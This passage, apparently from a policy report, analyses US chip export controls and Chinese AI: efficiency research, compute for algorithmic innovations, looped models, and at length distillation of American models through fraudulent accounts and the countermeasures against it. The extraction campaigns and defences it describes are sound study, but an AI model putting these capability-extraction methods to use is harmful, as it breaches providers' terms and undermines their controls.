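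RAND's commentary, published a week after the Brookings one, replied that laboratories with plenty of chips also economise on compute. They work within fixed compute budgets and release small, cheap models such as Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Haiku. By RAND's figures, the compute needed for a given level of performance had halved about every eight months for 12 years, mostly before the controls.

RAND remarks that start-ups would be leading the field if scarcity helped. This refutes the idea that less compute is always better, but not the more plausible claim that scarcity helps companies like DeepSeek, which have excellent engineers and somewhat fewer chips than they want. Start-ups usually lack engineers, data and money as well as chips, and nobody thinks a shortage of chips makes up for all of that.

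RAND's other reply was that the controls need time to take effect. DeepSeek bought its 10,000 A100s before the controls and trained V3 on H800s from the year when Nvidia could still sell them in China. This weakens V3 as evidence that the controls have failed, and equally as evidence that they prompted innovation, since a shortage that had hardly begun could not have been much of an incentive.

### Whether Chinese research turned towards efficiency

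To look for a change in research effort, Jin and colleagues searched the titles and abstracts of AI preprints from 2022 to 2025 for six topics related to saving compute, such as compressing models, adapting a model by training only a small part of it, and running models on phones. For each topic, they compared the gap between the Chinese and American counts in every quarter with the gap in the third quarter of 2022, just before the first controls. China gained on the United States in several topics, including compression and faster inference.

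This fits the prediction, but the measure has a serious weakness because Jin and colleagues compared numbers of papers, counted once for each author, rather than the share of each country's research that dealt with efficiency. Suppose both countries start with 1,000 authorships a quarter, a tenth of them on efficiency. If the Chinese total grows to 1,500 and the American total stays the same, China moves 50 authorships ahead on efficiency even though the subject still makes up a tenth of its research. Chinese AI research did grow quickly in these years, according to the same paper.

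The data also begin in January 2022, only three quarters before the controls, which is too short a period to tell whether China was already gaining. ChatGPT came out less than eight weeks after the October 2022 rules, and researchers everywhere then became interested in running large language models cheaply, regardless of export controls.

Jin and colleagues also studied GitHub, a website where programmers share code. Programmers who want to modify someone else's project there usually start by making a copy, called a fork. The researchers counted forks in the weeks around four American policy events: the CHIPS and Science Act of August 2022 and the export rules of October 2022, October 2023 and December 2024. Forks of projects related to language models rose by 0.143 per project per week in the series associated with China and by 0.012 in the American series. The difference is about one additional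 fork per project every eight weeks. To check for general trends in programming, they made the same comparison for projects unrelated to language models.

The country labels are unreliable because Jin and colleagues inferred them from the time of day, assigning every fork made before six in the evening to China and all later ones to the United States. GitHub's public records use Universal Time, so the "Chinese" series would include the whole European working day and the morning on the American east coast. Because the Chinese series covers 18 hours of the day and the American series only six, the Chinese series would still rise three times as much if forks were spread evenly over the day and rose equally all over the world. The measured ratio is about 12, so this cannot explain the whole difference.

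DeepSeek released V3 less than four weeks after the December 2024 export rules, and a popular Chinese model would attract Chinese programmers regardless of US policy. The CHIPS Act mainly subsidises chip factories in the United States, so it is an odd choice for measuring the response to a shortage in China. Most importantly, forks indicate interest in open software, and people copy open models for many reasons besides saving compute.

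The study therefore establishes an association at most. A better test would compare the share of efficiency papers in China with the share in countries where researchers also have few chips but face no export controls. If the Chinese share rose faster after each tightening of the controls, it would be much harder to attribute the rise to general enthusiasm for language models.

### How much compute the inventions took

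A shortage of chips could also prevent researchers from finding efficient methods, because they need compute to test their ideas. Barnett (2025), in *Compute Requirements for Algorithmic Innovation in Frontier AI Models*, measured how much compute went into 36 pre-training innovations used in Meta's Llama 3 or DeepSeek's V3, including some that the two companies had adopted in earlier models. For each innovation, Barnett added up the operations needed to train every model in the experiments of the paper that introduced it, and recorded the speed of the hardware where the paper gave enough detail.

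| Innovation | Origin | Operations in the published experiments |
|---|---|---|
| Transformer (2017) | United States | 4.0 × 10<sup>19</sup> |
| Rotary encoding of word positions (2021) | China | 9.6 × 10<sup>19</sup> |
| FlashAttention, a faster way to compute attention (2022) | United States | 6.2 × 10<sup>20</sup> |
| Adjustable bonus for balancing experts (2024) | China | 2.8 × 10<sup>21</sup> |
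| Many small experts (2024) | China | 1.2 × 10<sup>23</sup> |
| Multi-head latent attention (2024) | China | 1.6 × 10<sup>23</sup> |
| Multi-token prediction, Meta's version (2024) | United States and France | 3.9 × 10<sup>23</sup> |

For comparison, V3's pre-training took about 3.3 × 10<sup>24</sup> operations. Nine of the 36 innovations needed almost no compute, because they rearrange a calculation without changing its result. Researchers can test such a method in a few steps without training a whole model, though they may need many chips at once.

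Barnett then found that about half of these innovations would still have been possible if no project could have used more compute than OpenAI used to train GPT-2 in 2019. About half would also have been possible if each project had been limited to hardware equivalent to eight H100s. Barnett concluded that the export controls are unlikely to slow the invention of better algorithms in rival countries, because those countries probably already have enough hardware.

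The compute requirements are rising quickly, though. Among innovations that needed more than a negligible amount of compute, the number of operations used in experiments grew about 2.5-fold a year (95 per cent interval 1.9 to 3.4), and the speed of the hardware grew 2.1-fold a year. Compute per dollar improved only about 1.3-fold a year, so researchers were also spending more on each innovation. If these trends continue, the median innovation in 2028 will need around 1,000 H100s and 10<sup>24</sup> operations.

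All five of the DeepSeek contributions that Barnett lists are among the 15 of the 36 that needed the most compute, and a limit at GPT-2's compute would have ruled them all out. But Chinese developers have never been close to such a limit. The experiments behind all five took about 16 per cent as much compute as V3's pre-training, which DeepSeek's cluster of 2,048 H800s could have supplied in about nine days. Even the 1,000 H100s projected for 2028 are a tiny fraction of the 2.8 million H100-equivalents that ChinaTalk estimates Chinese developers could use in spring 2026.

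The true compute requirements are higher, because published papers mostly leave out failed experiments. If DeepSeek had run nine failed experiments of the same size for every successful one, the five innovations together would have taken about three months on the V3 cluster, longer than training V3 itself. Barnett's count also leaves out the earlier research that a method builds on and later tests of whether the method still helps in large models, which often take much more compute than the experiments in the first paper. On the other hand, researchers with fewer chips might have tested the same ideas with less compute.

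Barnett also could not include innovations that closed laboratories such as OpenAI and Anthropic kept secret, and these may need more compute because those laboratories work at the largest scale. The study excludes papers with too little information about their hardware, and it does not cover post-training, including the reinforcement learning behind R1 and later reasoning models. In 2025 post-training took much less compute than pre-training, so its methods may have needed less compute to develop, but Barnett warned that this might change as developers spent more on reinforcement learning.

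Barnett's results show that controls need not stop innovation, but they are not evidence that controls cause it. They are based on which past discoveries would have fitted under a compute limit, and that cannot show whether the limit would have led to new ones. Barnett considers it plausible that strict limits would push researchers towards methods that need less compute, but the data cannot test this because the leading laboratories in the study had plenty of compute.

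Barnett's list of 36 innovations in two of the leading open models of 2024 allows a rough check of whether a chip shortage produces such innovations. Fifteen appeared after the first controls in October 2022. DeepSeek produced five of these, and the other ten came from researchers outside China, whom the controls did not affect. Barnett thinks the list probably overstates the Chinese share, because companies tend to cite their own work.

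The list is also relevant to RAND's argument about start-ups. Barnett attributes seven of the 36 innovations, including FlashAttention, to universities, which usually have far fewer chips than companies. Researchers with little compute can evidently make important discoveries, but companies made most of those listed.

### Whether more researchers can replace missing compute

A developer with too few chips might compensate with more or better researchers, who could design experiments more carefully and abandon bad ideas sooner. How well this works depends on the elasticity of substitution (σ) between compute and researchers. If σ is greater than one, the developer can replace compute with researchers fairly easily. If σ is less than one, each is of limited use without the other, and at zero the developer needs them in fixed proportions.

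Whitfill and Wu (2025), in *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?*, estimated σ from the spending of OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and DeepSeek between 2014 and 2024. They wanted to know whether AI systems that do AI research would eventually run short of compute, but the same number matters for a country short of chips. Their method relies on changes in relative prices. If *K* is a company's research compute, *H* the number of its staff, *w* the average wage and *r* the price of compute, a company that keeps its costs as low as possible will follow

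ln(*K*/*H*) = σ ln(*w*/*r*) + constant.

Wages rose over the period while compute became much cheaper. The more a company increased its compute per employee in response, the easier it must have been to replace researchers with compute. From this, Whitfill and Wu estimated the elasticity of substitution (σ) at 2.58, which means that the two replace each other easily.

Whitfill and Wu then tried a second model, in which they replaced a company's total research compute with the number of near-full-scale experiments it could afford. They did this because larger models need larger experiments to test ideas for them. Each of these experiments became more expensive even as compute became cheaper. In this model, σ was −0.10. A negative value is impossible, but the estimate is statistically indistinguishable from zero, which would mean that researchers could not substitute for experiments at all.

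The two estimates imply very different effects for the controls. Suppose compute and researchers are equally important at the start, and a developer loses half its research compute. If σ is 2.58, its research effort falls by about 27 per cent, and it could recover by hiring 62 per cent more researchers. If σ is zero, its research effort falls by half, and hiring more researchers would not reduce the loss.

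Both estimates rest on weak data. Whitfill and Wu had only 27 yearly observations, and DeepSeek's cover just 2023 and 2024. They had no direct figures for research compute, so they assumed it was always a third of training compute, based on one press report about OpenAI in 2024. This assumption is a particular problem for the second model because it implies that the number of large experiments never changed. Whitfill and Wu do not say which model is right. The question was still open more than a year later, when *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (2026) and *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (2026) both cited them and treated a shortage of compute for experiments as a possible bottleneck.

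Under the second model, a shortage could do less harm to research if a developer trains smaller models. A developer that trains models a tenth of the size needs a tenth of the compute to run the same number of experiments near full scale. A Chinese company could therefore learn a great deal about training small models well, but it would have more trouble finding methods whose benefits appear only in very large models.

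### How large the gains would have to be

The controls backfire only if the efficiency gains they lead to outweigh the loss of chips. The lag formula gives a rough idea of how large those gains must be. Suppose the leader would have five times the follower's compute without controls, and the controls halve the follower's supply, raising the ratio to ten. If each year efficiency triples and the follower's compute grows 2.5-fold, the lag increases from about 9.6 months to 13.7.

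Doubling the follower's efficiency would cancel this unless the leader benefited too. If the leader adopts the same methods, the ratio returns to ten and later advances again take 13.7 months to match. DeepSeek published V3's methods, so American developers could use them too, and Nvidia's engineers soon did.

Shared methods could shorten the lag if they permanently raised the whole field's rate of progress, because the follower would then reach the leader's earlier models sooner. But that rate would have to rise from threefold to about sevenfold a year just to offset the halved supply. The controls would have to cause a very large number of additional discoveries to produce that increase.

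### Chinese methods after V3

DeepSeek and its Chinese competitors have kept finding ways to save compute. In ordinary attention, the model compares each new token with every earlier one, so the work per token grows with the length of the text. DeepSeek's V3.2, released in 2025, uses sparse attention instead. A small component scores the earlier tokens with little computation, and the model runs the full calculation on only the 2,048 that score highest, which is less than 2 per cent of the tokens in a 128,000-token text. Researchers at OpenAI had published a form of sparse attention in 2019, but it used fixed patterns, whereas DeepSeek's model learns which tokens to choose.

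Zhipu has taken this further. Its GLM-5.2 chooses the tokens in one layer and reuses the choice in the next three, which cuts the computation per token by a factor of 2.9 in a text of a million tokens, according to *Top Agentic Performance, Low Cost*. A small draft model also proposes several tokens at a time for the main model to check, and the main model accepts about 5.5 of them at once, up from 4.6 in GLM-5.1. These savings are most useful to companies whose customers run AI agents on long tasks, and American companies have many such customers too.

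Moonshot trained its 2025 model Kimi K2 with a version of Muon, a method for deciding how much to adjust each of a model's weights during training. Moonshot had estimated that Muon needs about half as much compute as the standard method. Keller Jordan, a researcher in the United States, devised Muon in 2024 for a contest to train a small model as quickly as possible on eight H100s, and Moonshot then made it work at very large scale. The contest is an example of scarcity encouraging invention, but the scarcity came from the contest's rules rather than from export controls.

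In the most ambitious recent claim, Zhipu says that its 750-billion-parameter GLM-5.4, announced on 23 November 2026, is on a level with models of two to three trillion parameters. *GLM-5.4 Runs Its Middle Layers Twice* (Maier, 2026) explains that text passes once through the first 26 layers, twice through the next 28, and once through the last 24. The second pass uses the same weights to refine the results of the first, which adds depth without adding parameters.

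In Zhipu's early versions, the numbers passed between layers grew with each pass, and the later layers received inputs unlike those in training. To correct this, Zhipu added an adjustable gate that controls how much of each update the model keeps. Simply running the layers twice would also have doubled the memory needed for earlier tokens, so the second pass mostly reuses what the first has stored.

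Zhipu tested the method on a model with 30 billion parameters, training one version with the loop and one without. The looped version used about 10 per cent more training compute.

| Test | Without the loop | With the loop |
|---|---|---|
| Competition mathematics (AIME25) | 19.2 | 30.4 |
| Graduate-level science (GPQA-Diamond) | 47.6 | 56.3 |
| Reasoning over long texts (AA-LCR) | 40.3 | 47.7 |
| General knowledge (MMLU-Pro) | 71.7 | 75.1 |
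| Following instructions (IFBench) | 50.2 | 53.5 |

These are large gains for a small increase in compute. They do not show that a looped model can match one three times its size, because neither version in the test was larger than the other. When Zhipu announced GLM-5.4, it published no test scores for the model itself, only a comparison with its predecessor, GLM-5.3. GLM-5.4 won 51 per cent of the time, lost 23 per cent and tied the rest. Maier also notes that looped models trained from scratch have tended to do worse than ordinary ones with the same training budget. Zhipu avoided this by converting its existing GLM-5 base model, which had already been through a full training run.

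GLM-5.4 is a poor example of innovation induced by a chip shortage. The controls have left Chinese developers with chips such as the H20 and Huawei's Ascend, which calculate slowly but have comparatively fast memory. One would expect developers to invent methods that save calculations, even if those methods use more memory. GLM-5.4 instead uses looping, which runs 28 of its 78 layers twice and adds about 36 per cent to the calculations for each token. A looped model does need less memory than a larger model of the same quality, which may help while Huawei is short of memory chips.

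The idea also predates the controls, since the Universal Transformer reused its layers in this way in 2018. Thinking Machines Lab, an American company, announced a looped model three days before Zhipu did, a coincidence Willison pointed out in *GLM-5.4* (2026). According to the company's *Introducing Inkling 2 Mini* (2026), the model runs its middle layers three times for every token and is small enough for a laptop. Artificial Analysis' *Thinking Machines has released Inkling 2 Mini, an open weights looped transformer* (2026) found that it matches Alibaba's Qwen3.8 27B on a combined index of tests while using about 2.8 times less compute.

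Thinking Machines Lab can legally buy any chip that Nvidia sells. It is much smaller than OpenAI or Google, so it may have wanted more chips than it could afford, but wanting to sell a model that runs on a laptop is reason enough to save memory. The largest American companies also economise. In the same comparison, OpenAI's GPT-6 Luna scored 28 on the index at $0.15 per task, while Inkling 2 Mini scored 20 at $0.59. Prices are only a rough guide to compute because they include profit margins, but these figures give little sign that OpenAI has neglected efficiency because it is well supplied with chips.

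Chinese developers have continued to scale up their models rather than rely on efficiency alone. Hugging Face's *GLM-5* reports that between GLM-4.5 and GLM-5, Zhipu increased the total parameters from 355 to 744 billion, the parameters used for each token from 32 to 40 billion, and the training data from 23 to 28.5 trillion tokens. Estimated at six operations per active parameter per token, pre-training GLM-5 took about 6.8 × 10<sup>24</sup> operations, roughly 55 per cent more than GLM-4.5 and twice as many as V3. Interconnects' *GLM-5.3* describes a training process dominated by reinforcement learning, and reports that Zhipu credited that model's improvement to a larger variety of reinforcement learning tasks.

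DeepSeek has also been trying to build larger models. In February 2026, its next major model, with about a trillion parameters, was behind schedule because of its growing size, according to a South China Morning Post report cited in The Decoder's *Chinese AI lab Zhipu releases GLM-5 under MIT license*.

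## Distillation as a substitute for compute

In distillation, a developer trains its model, the student, on the output of a stronger model, the teacher. This differs from methods such as V3's mixture of experts, which save compute by changing how a model works. American officials consider distillation the main reason Chinese models have narrowed the gap. If they are right, much of China's apparent efficiency depends on American compute.

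### How distillation works

In the original form of distillation, the student learns from the probabilities that the teacher assigns to each possible answer. Companies that sell access to a model mostly provide text, so an outside developer has to work with that. The text can take several forms:

- **Answers.** The student learns to predict the teacher's reply to a question, one token at a time, just as it learned to predict web pages in pre-training.
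- **Reasoning traces.** The teacher's intermediate steps come with the answer, so the student also learns how to reach it.
- **Records of agents' actions.** An AI agent that is fixing a program opens files, runs tests and edits code. A student trained on the record learns what to do next at each point.
- **Grades.** The student attempts a task itself and the teacher scores the attempt. The developer can then use reinforcement learning on tasks that a computer cannot check automatically, such as writing.

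Distillation saves compute because the student model learns from a teacher model's solutions instead of having to find its own by trial and error. When DeepSeek trained R1 with reinforcement learning, the model made 16 attempts at each question, and the training program compared their scores. If a model has a 1 per cent chance of solving a problem, all 16 attempts will fail 85 per cent of the time, and the model then learns nothing from them. It would need 100 attempts on average to succeed once. A teacher that can already solve the problem supplies a full solution right away. The student can also learn from every token of that solution, whereas reinforcement learning gives it one score for an attempt that may run to thousands of tokens.

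*Two mathematical models of knowledge distillation* (2026) supports this explanation in two settings simple enough to analyze exactly. The distilled student reached the same solution as a student trained directly on correct answers, but its training was more efficient. Language models are far more complicated, so the result is only suggestive.

Distillation differs from both copying a model's weights and following a published method. Someone who steals or downloads the weights has the whole model and does not need to train anything, whereas distillation requires a base model and a training run, and the student resembles the teacher mainly on the kinds of task in the training examples. A developer that follows a published method must still do the training itself, including the search for solutions.

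### Distillation against reinforcement learning

An experiment in *DeepSeek-R1* (2025), the paper that introduced the model, comes close to comparing a developer that has only a leading model's training method with one that has the model's outputs. DeepSeek trained both versions from Qwen2.5-32B, an open-weight Alibaba model with 32 billion parameters.

One version received large-scale reinforcement learning on mathematics, programming and science problems. It trained for over 10,000 steps, each with 16 attempts at each of 32 questions, or more than five million attempts in total. The other version received no reinforcement learning and trained on about 800,000 examples from R1's development. Roughly 600,000 of these were reasoning examples. DeepSeek produced them by having an intermediate version of R1 attempt each problem several times and keeping only the correct attempts.

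| Test | 32B with reinforcement learning | 32B distilled from R1 | R1 itself |
|---|---|---|---|
| Competition mathematics (AIME 2024) | 47.0 | 72.6 | 79.8 |
| Mathematics (MATH-500) | 91.6 | 94.3 | 97.3 |
| Graduate-level science (GPQA-Diamond) | 55.0 | 62.1 | 71.5 |
| Programming (LiveCodeBench) | 40.2 | 57.2 | 65.9 |

The distilled version scored higher on every test, with a 26-point lead in competition mathematics. DeepSeek does not seem to have handicapped the other version, since it scored about the same as QwQ-32B-Preview, Alibaba's reasoning model of the same size. But DeepSeek trained the two versions on different sets of questions and also trained the distilled one on about 200,000 general examples, so distillation may not account for the whole difference.

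DeepSeek concluded that small models trained with this kind of reinforcement learning may never match distilled ones, even with enormous amounts of compute. It added that advancing "beyond the boundaries of human intelligence" may still take stronger base models and more reinforcement learning.

### What the traces cost

In the same paper, DeepSeek reports that the 804,745 examples averaged 5,355 tokens each, or 4.3 billion in total, and took about 5,000 H800-hours to create. At DeepSeek's usual rate of $2 an hour, that cost roughly $10,000.

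The student model trained on the examples two or three times. At six operations per parameter per token, this took 1.7 to 2.5 × 10<sup>21</sup> operations. H800s running at 40 per cent of their maximum speed would need about 1,200 to 1,700 chip-hours, at a cost of $2,300 to $3,500. The whole distillation therefore cost about $13,000, or perhaps a few thousand dollars more if the chips ran less efficiently.

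DeepSeek did not publish how much compute it used for the reinforcement learning run on the 32-billion-parameter model. The closest comparison is R1-Zero, a version of R1 that DeepSeek trained with reinforcement learning alone. R1-Zero uses 37 billion parameters per token, and its run had about as many steps and the same number of attempts per step. That run took 101,000 H800-hours, about 15 times as many as the distillation. The smaller model's run probably took fewer hours than R1-Zero's, because R1-Zero was allowed longer answers late in training and is harder to run.

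The $13,000 excludes the cost of making the teacher. DeepSeek had already spent about $5.9 million on training V3 and turning it into R1. A developer that uses someone else's model as the teacher pays for access instead. At an assumed price of $10 per million tokens, 4.3 billion tokens would cost $43,000. If the developer had to buy four attempts for each one it kept, it would pay about $172,000.

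### How close a student can get to its teacher

The 32-billion-parameter model distilled from R1 scored within eight points of R1 in competition mathematics but more than nine points below it in graduate-level science. The smallest distilled model, with 1.5 billion parameters, had more uneven results. It scored 28.9 in competition mathematics, against 9.3 for GPT-4o and 16.0 for Claude 3.5 Sonnet, but only 33.8 in graduate-level science, against their 49.9 and 65.0. It beat both on one programming test, Codeforces, but was well behind both on another, LiveCodeBench. Distillation can therefore make a model appear to match the frontier on one test when it is far behind on others.

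*Different Teachers, Different Capabilities* (2026) also found uneven gains when it trained a student with 600 million parameters to summarise and classify news articles. The student processed 500 articles in about seven minutes, while the teacher took 5.4 hours. It closed 58 per cent of the gap to its teacher in summary quality but only about a third in classification, where it did no better than a model given a few examples in its instructions. It also sometimes made things up when the source article was short.

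*The Distillation Game* (2026) measured how much reasoning traces add to bare answers by training a three-billion-parameter version of Meta's Llama on output from three commercial models.

| Training data | School mathematics (GSM8K) | Harder mathematics (MATH) |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.8 | 1.0 |
| Questions and answers only | 3.4 | 11.3 |
| Gemini 3 Flash Preview traces | 51.8 | 12.1 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 traces | 53.6 | 16.3 |
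| GPT-5.4 mini traces | 54.8 | 14.8 |

Traces made a very large difference on the school problems. Some of that may be due to format, because the untrained model's score of below 1 per cent suggests that it was not answering in the expected way. On the harder problems, the student scored between one and five points higher with traces than with answers alone. A student this small may lack the capacity to use a more difficult argument even when it is written out.

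Researchers disagree about whether the strongest teacher is the best one. *Beyond Imitation* (2026) cites earlier findings that small models can struggle with traces from stronger reasoners. It therefore proposes measuring how often a student can finish a correct solution after seeing part of it. *Revisiting the Capacity Gap in Chain-of-Thought Distillation from a Practical Perspective* (2026) found, in experiments with two model families, that the mismatch is real but that a stronger teacher's advantages can outweigh it. A major advantage is that a stronger teacher solves more questions and so provides more usable examples. Neither paper tested students anywhere near the size of leading Chinese models, which should have less trouble following a strong teacher.

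A student could in principle overtake its teacher. R1 solved 79.8 per cent of the competition problems on a typical single attempt, but it solved 90 per cent at least once in 64 attempts. A developer who can check the answers and keep only the correct ones gets training data better than the teacher's average output. The developer can also combine several teachers with different strengths, or follow distillation with reinforcement learning, though that would take more chips. DeepSeek expected reinforcement learning to improve its distilled models substantially but left that work to others.

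### The evidence that Chinese developers distil American models

In the most detailed accusation, *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (February 2026), Anthropic said that three Chinese laboratories had distilled Claude by generating over 16 million exchanges with it through about 24,000 fraudulent accounts. Anthropic does not sell access to Claude in China, and it forbids customers to train competing models on Claude's output without permission.

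| Laboratory | Exchanges | Main targets |
|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek | More than 150,000 | Reasoning, grading for reinforcement learning, rewording politically sensitive answers |
| Moonshot | More than 3.4 million | Agents, tool use, programming, data analysis, images |
| MiniMax | More than 13 million | Programming agents and tool use |

Anthropic detected MiniMax's distillation campaign before MiniMax had released the model it was training. When Anthropic launched a new Claude model during the campaign, MiniMax redirected nearly half its traffic to the new model within 24 hours.

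Anthropic says it traced the accounts through technical records, and that in some cases other companies had seen the same users. It has not published those records, and it competes with the laboratories it accuses. The number of exchanges is also a poor measure of how much they helped. DeepSeek's 150,000 exchanges are fewer than a fifth of the examples it used to distil R1 into smaller models, although a few thousand well-chosen ones can matter a great deal.

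Other American companies made similar complaints that month. OpenAI told a congressional committee that DeepSeek employees had bypassed its access restrictions to collect outputs, according to Just Security. Google cited an attack that sent 100,000 queries to its Gemini models, Lawfare reported.

In September 2026 the National Security Agency, the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency and the FBI issued a joint cybersecurity advisory accusing DeepSeek, Moonshot, Alibaba, MiniMax, StepFun and Zhipu of extracting billions of tokens from American models since at least late 2024, probably with the Chinese government's knowledge. The agencies said distillation was "the core—not merely a supplement" of these companies' strategy. They also called DeepSeek's $5.6 million figure misleading because it left out the true cost of distilled data.

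The advisory gives little evidence that an outsider could check, and parts of it are hard to reconcile with the models' release dates. It lists 12 American models that DeepSeek supposedly distilled between late 2024 and mid-2025 to train R1 and V3. The list includes GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.5, which came out in August and September 2025, many months after both Chinese models. The agencies may have meant later versions, such as V3.2, but in that case the list is not evidence of whether the original V3 cost as little as DeepSeek claimed.

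DeepSeek says it pre-trained V3 on ordinary web pages and e-books and did not deliberately include synthetic data. It admits that some of those pages contained many answers written by OpenAI's models, so V3 may have learned from those models indirectly. DeepSeek's account covers only pre-training, so it does not rule out distillation in post-training, where a developer would be most likely to use it.

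The accusation about Kimi K3 fits the timing better. The agencies say Moonshot trained it partly on a significant amount of data from Claude Fable 5. Anthropic launched Fable 5 on 9 June 2026, according to its announcement *Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5*, about five weeks before Moonshot announced K3. The company had probably finished most of K3's pre-training before Fable 5 launched, so if the accusation is true, Moonshot used the Fable 5 data mainly in the last stages of training.

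Some Chinese use of American models' outputs is publicly documented. *China taps US AI models to train homegrown rivals* (AsiaOne, 2026) describes a Reuters review of more than 300 Chinese papers, patents, company disclosures, job advertisements and government documents. In one case, researchers at Shanghai Jiao Tong University selected about 5,000 answers from OpenAI's o1 and turned them into 10,750 training examples in two languages for a 72-billion-parameter Alibaba model. In another, Alibaba's researchers used GPT-4 and GPT-4o to write training material in languages other than Chinese for smaller Qwen models. An earlier Reuters review, carried by MyJoyOnline, found Chinese military researchers doing much the same for specialised defence systems.

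These documents show that the practice is common and that many Chinese researchers do not hide it. They are weaker evidence about the largest Chinese models, because most of the examples involve small models, narrow tasks or a few thousand answers. Cheung (2026), in *Chinese Research Details Distillation for Military Use*, goes further, concluding from Chinese papers from 2024 to 2026 that distillation is essential to the rise of Chinese models. Cheung argues that step-by-step reasoning is the most valuable ability to distill because it is the most expensive to build.

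### China's reply and the dispute over how much distillation explains

Chinese officials defended distillation as a standard technique when American officials raised it at talks in Chengdu in July 2026, according to AsiaOne. They said they were open to acting against intellectual-property theft but made no firm commitments. Chinese government policy encourages distillation as a way to spread AI through manufacturing, though the documents Reuters reviewed contain no instruction for companies to distil American models.

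The defence is correct that distillation is a common and legitimate technique. Anthropic itself says so, and says that leading laboratories routinely distil their own models into cheaper versions. The dispute is over using another company's model without its permission. A commentary from Fudan University in Shanghai argues that Washington has stretched an older story about Chinese theft to cover distillation, and predicts further sanctions on models and algorithms.

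An American official who knew about the Chengdu talks told Reuters that Washington considers industrial-scale distillation the main reason the gap has narrowed. Two people familiar with Chinese developers called distillation one factor, alongside engineering, algorithms, data and model design. All three spoke anonymously, and each side has an interest in promoting its own account.

DeepSeek's experiments give some support to the second view. Reinforcement learning raised R1-Zero's score in competition mathematics from 15.6 to 77.9 per cent without training on any teacher's traces. V3 could already have absorbed traces from the web, so DeepSeek repeated the method on a small Alibaba mathematics model released in August 2024, the month before o1. Its score on the same competition rose to 22.3 per cent, against 7.9 per cent for Alibaba's ordinary version. The model was much smaller and improved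 much less, but it cannot have copied the improvement from o1. V3's low training compute was also mostly a result of its design, which distillation does not explain.

Distillation probably matters more for agents that write software, the focus of most of Anthropic's 16 million exchanges. Good records of long tasks are scarce on the web, and producing them by trial and error takes a lot of compute. But nobody has published a comparison of the same large model trained with and without outputs from American models, which would settle the argument. Until someone does, calling distillation one important factor is easier to defend than calling it the main reason.

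The White House has been more cautious about what distillation can achieve. In April 2026 Michael Kratsios, the president's science adviser, wrote that distilled copies do not replicate the full capabilities of American models, according to the Washington Examiner's *China is conducting industrial-scale espionage to steal US AI technology* (2026). They only "appear to match" those models at a fraction of the cost, according to Axios' *U.S. accuses China of "industrial-scale" campaigns to steal AI secrets* (2026).

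### Does distillation replace chips or require them?

Some people see distillation as a way around the chip controls, since a lagging developer that lacks the chips to do the computing itself can buy or take the results. Anthropic agrees that distillation undermines the controls but argues that it also strengthens the case for them. In its view, extracting capabilities at scale "requires access to advanced chips", so the controls limit distillation as well as direct training.

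This looks wrong as a claim about the distillation step itself. Anthropic published no estimate of the chips involved, but its figures allow a rough one. If 16 million exchanges averaged 5,355 tokens, as DeepSeek's examples did, they would contain about 86 billion tokens. Training a model of V3's size on all of them two or three times would take between 1 and 2 per cent of the compute used to pre-train V3. V3's cluster of 2,048 H800s could do it in less than a day. If the exchanges were ten times as long, which is possible for records of agents, it would take about a week. Generating the answers takes a good deal of compute, but that happens on the American company's chips.

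Most of a follower's chips go to work other than distillation itself. The follower first needs a strong base model, and if it uses the teacher for grading, its own model still has to generate the attempts. It also has to run experiments and serve its users, although a smaller distilled model needs less compute to serve. Moonshot, which Anthropic and the three agencies accuse of distillation, still depends on chips. It expects the time between its major releases to stretch from six months to a year or more if it loses its offshore compute, according to The Business Times' *US chip curbs, distillation crackdown threaten Chinese AI model development* (2026).

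The opposite claim, that distillation cancels out the controls, depends on how much of a follower's compute distillation can replace. R1's reinforcement learning cost about $284,000. Replacing all of it with traces from o1 would have saved DeepSeek about 5 per cent of the combined cost of V3 and R1. With the earlier lag formula and growth rates, needing 5 per cent less compute shortens the lag by about nine days.

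Distillation saves more compute when developers spend more on reinforcement learning. If reinforcement learning took as much compute as pre-training, replacing it with distillation would halve the compute for the final run and shorten the follower's lag by about four months, as much as the controls would add by halving its chips. Reinforcement learning now dominates the training of some Chinese models, such as GLM-5.3, so distillation has probably become a bigger threat to the controls since R1.

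These figures probably understate the benefit. A follower with good examples from a teacher model can skip some of the experiments that show which data and tasks work. Experiments and other research take up most of a developer's compute. The comparison on the 32-billion-parameter model suggests that distillation can also give a small model abilities it would not reach through its own reinforcement learning. Epoch AI's guess that distillation could reduce a follower's compute needs several-fold is therefore plausible, though nobody has measured the reduction for a leading model.

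Distillation considerably weakens the chip controls, but developers still need chips. A follower with more chips can make better use of the same traces because it can train a larger student model and improve it further with reinforcement learning. Followers also have to wait until the teacher model is available, so they cannot distil a laboratory's best model while the laboratory uses it only internally.

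### Countermeasures

American companies can restrict distillation without chip controls because they decide who can use their models. Anthropic says it has built systems to detect patterns typical of distillation, such as huge numbers of similar requests aimed at one ability. It has also tightened identity checks for some types of account, shares information with other laboratories and cloud companies, and is developing ways to make Claude's output less useful for training rival models. The NSA, CISA and FBI recommend similar measures, including subtly changing the answers given to suspected distillers. The White House plans to share information about distillation attempts with companies and help them coordinate, according to ASIS International, an association of security professionals.

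These measures can harm honest customers, who may also send thousands of similar requests. A company that mistakes one of them for a distiller could end up selling that customer deliberately worse answers. Showing a summary instead of the full reasoning is less risky, but it protects the model only partially. *The Distillation Game* found that training on summaries improved a student model less than training on full traces, but still noticeably.

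The safeguards show early signs of working. The Business Times, citing unnamed sources, reports that they have slowed Chinese developers and partly caused the delay to Zhipu's next large model, GLM-5.5. But companies cannot do much about the answers that their customers publish. DeepSeek found a lot of OpenAI's output in the ordinary web pages it collected for V3, and developers who collect web pages later will find more.

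## How efficient methods and open weights spread, and who gains

Distillation mostly moves capabilities from American laboratories to Chinese ones. The argument that the controls defeat themselves also depends on movement in the other direction, with methods found under scarcity spreading beyond the companies that found them. Many of these methods have spread, but a developer that reads about one still has to implement it, test it and train a model with it. Open weights spread faster because anyone who downloads them can run the model the same day.

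### DeepSeek-V3's design

Moonshot and the French company Mistral both built later models on V3's overall design.

| | DeepSeek-V3 | Kimi K2 | Mistral Large 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Release | December 2024 | July 2025 | December 2025 |
| Total parameters | 671 billion | 1.04 trillion | 675 billion |
| Parameters used per token | 37 billion | 32.6 billion | 41 billion |
| Experts per layer | 256 | 384 | 128 |
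| Experts chosen per token | 8 | 8 | 4 |

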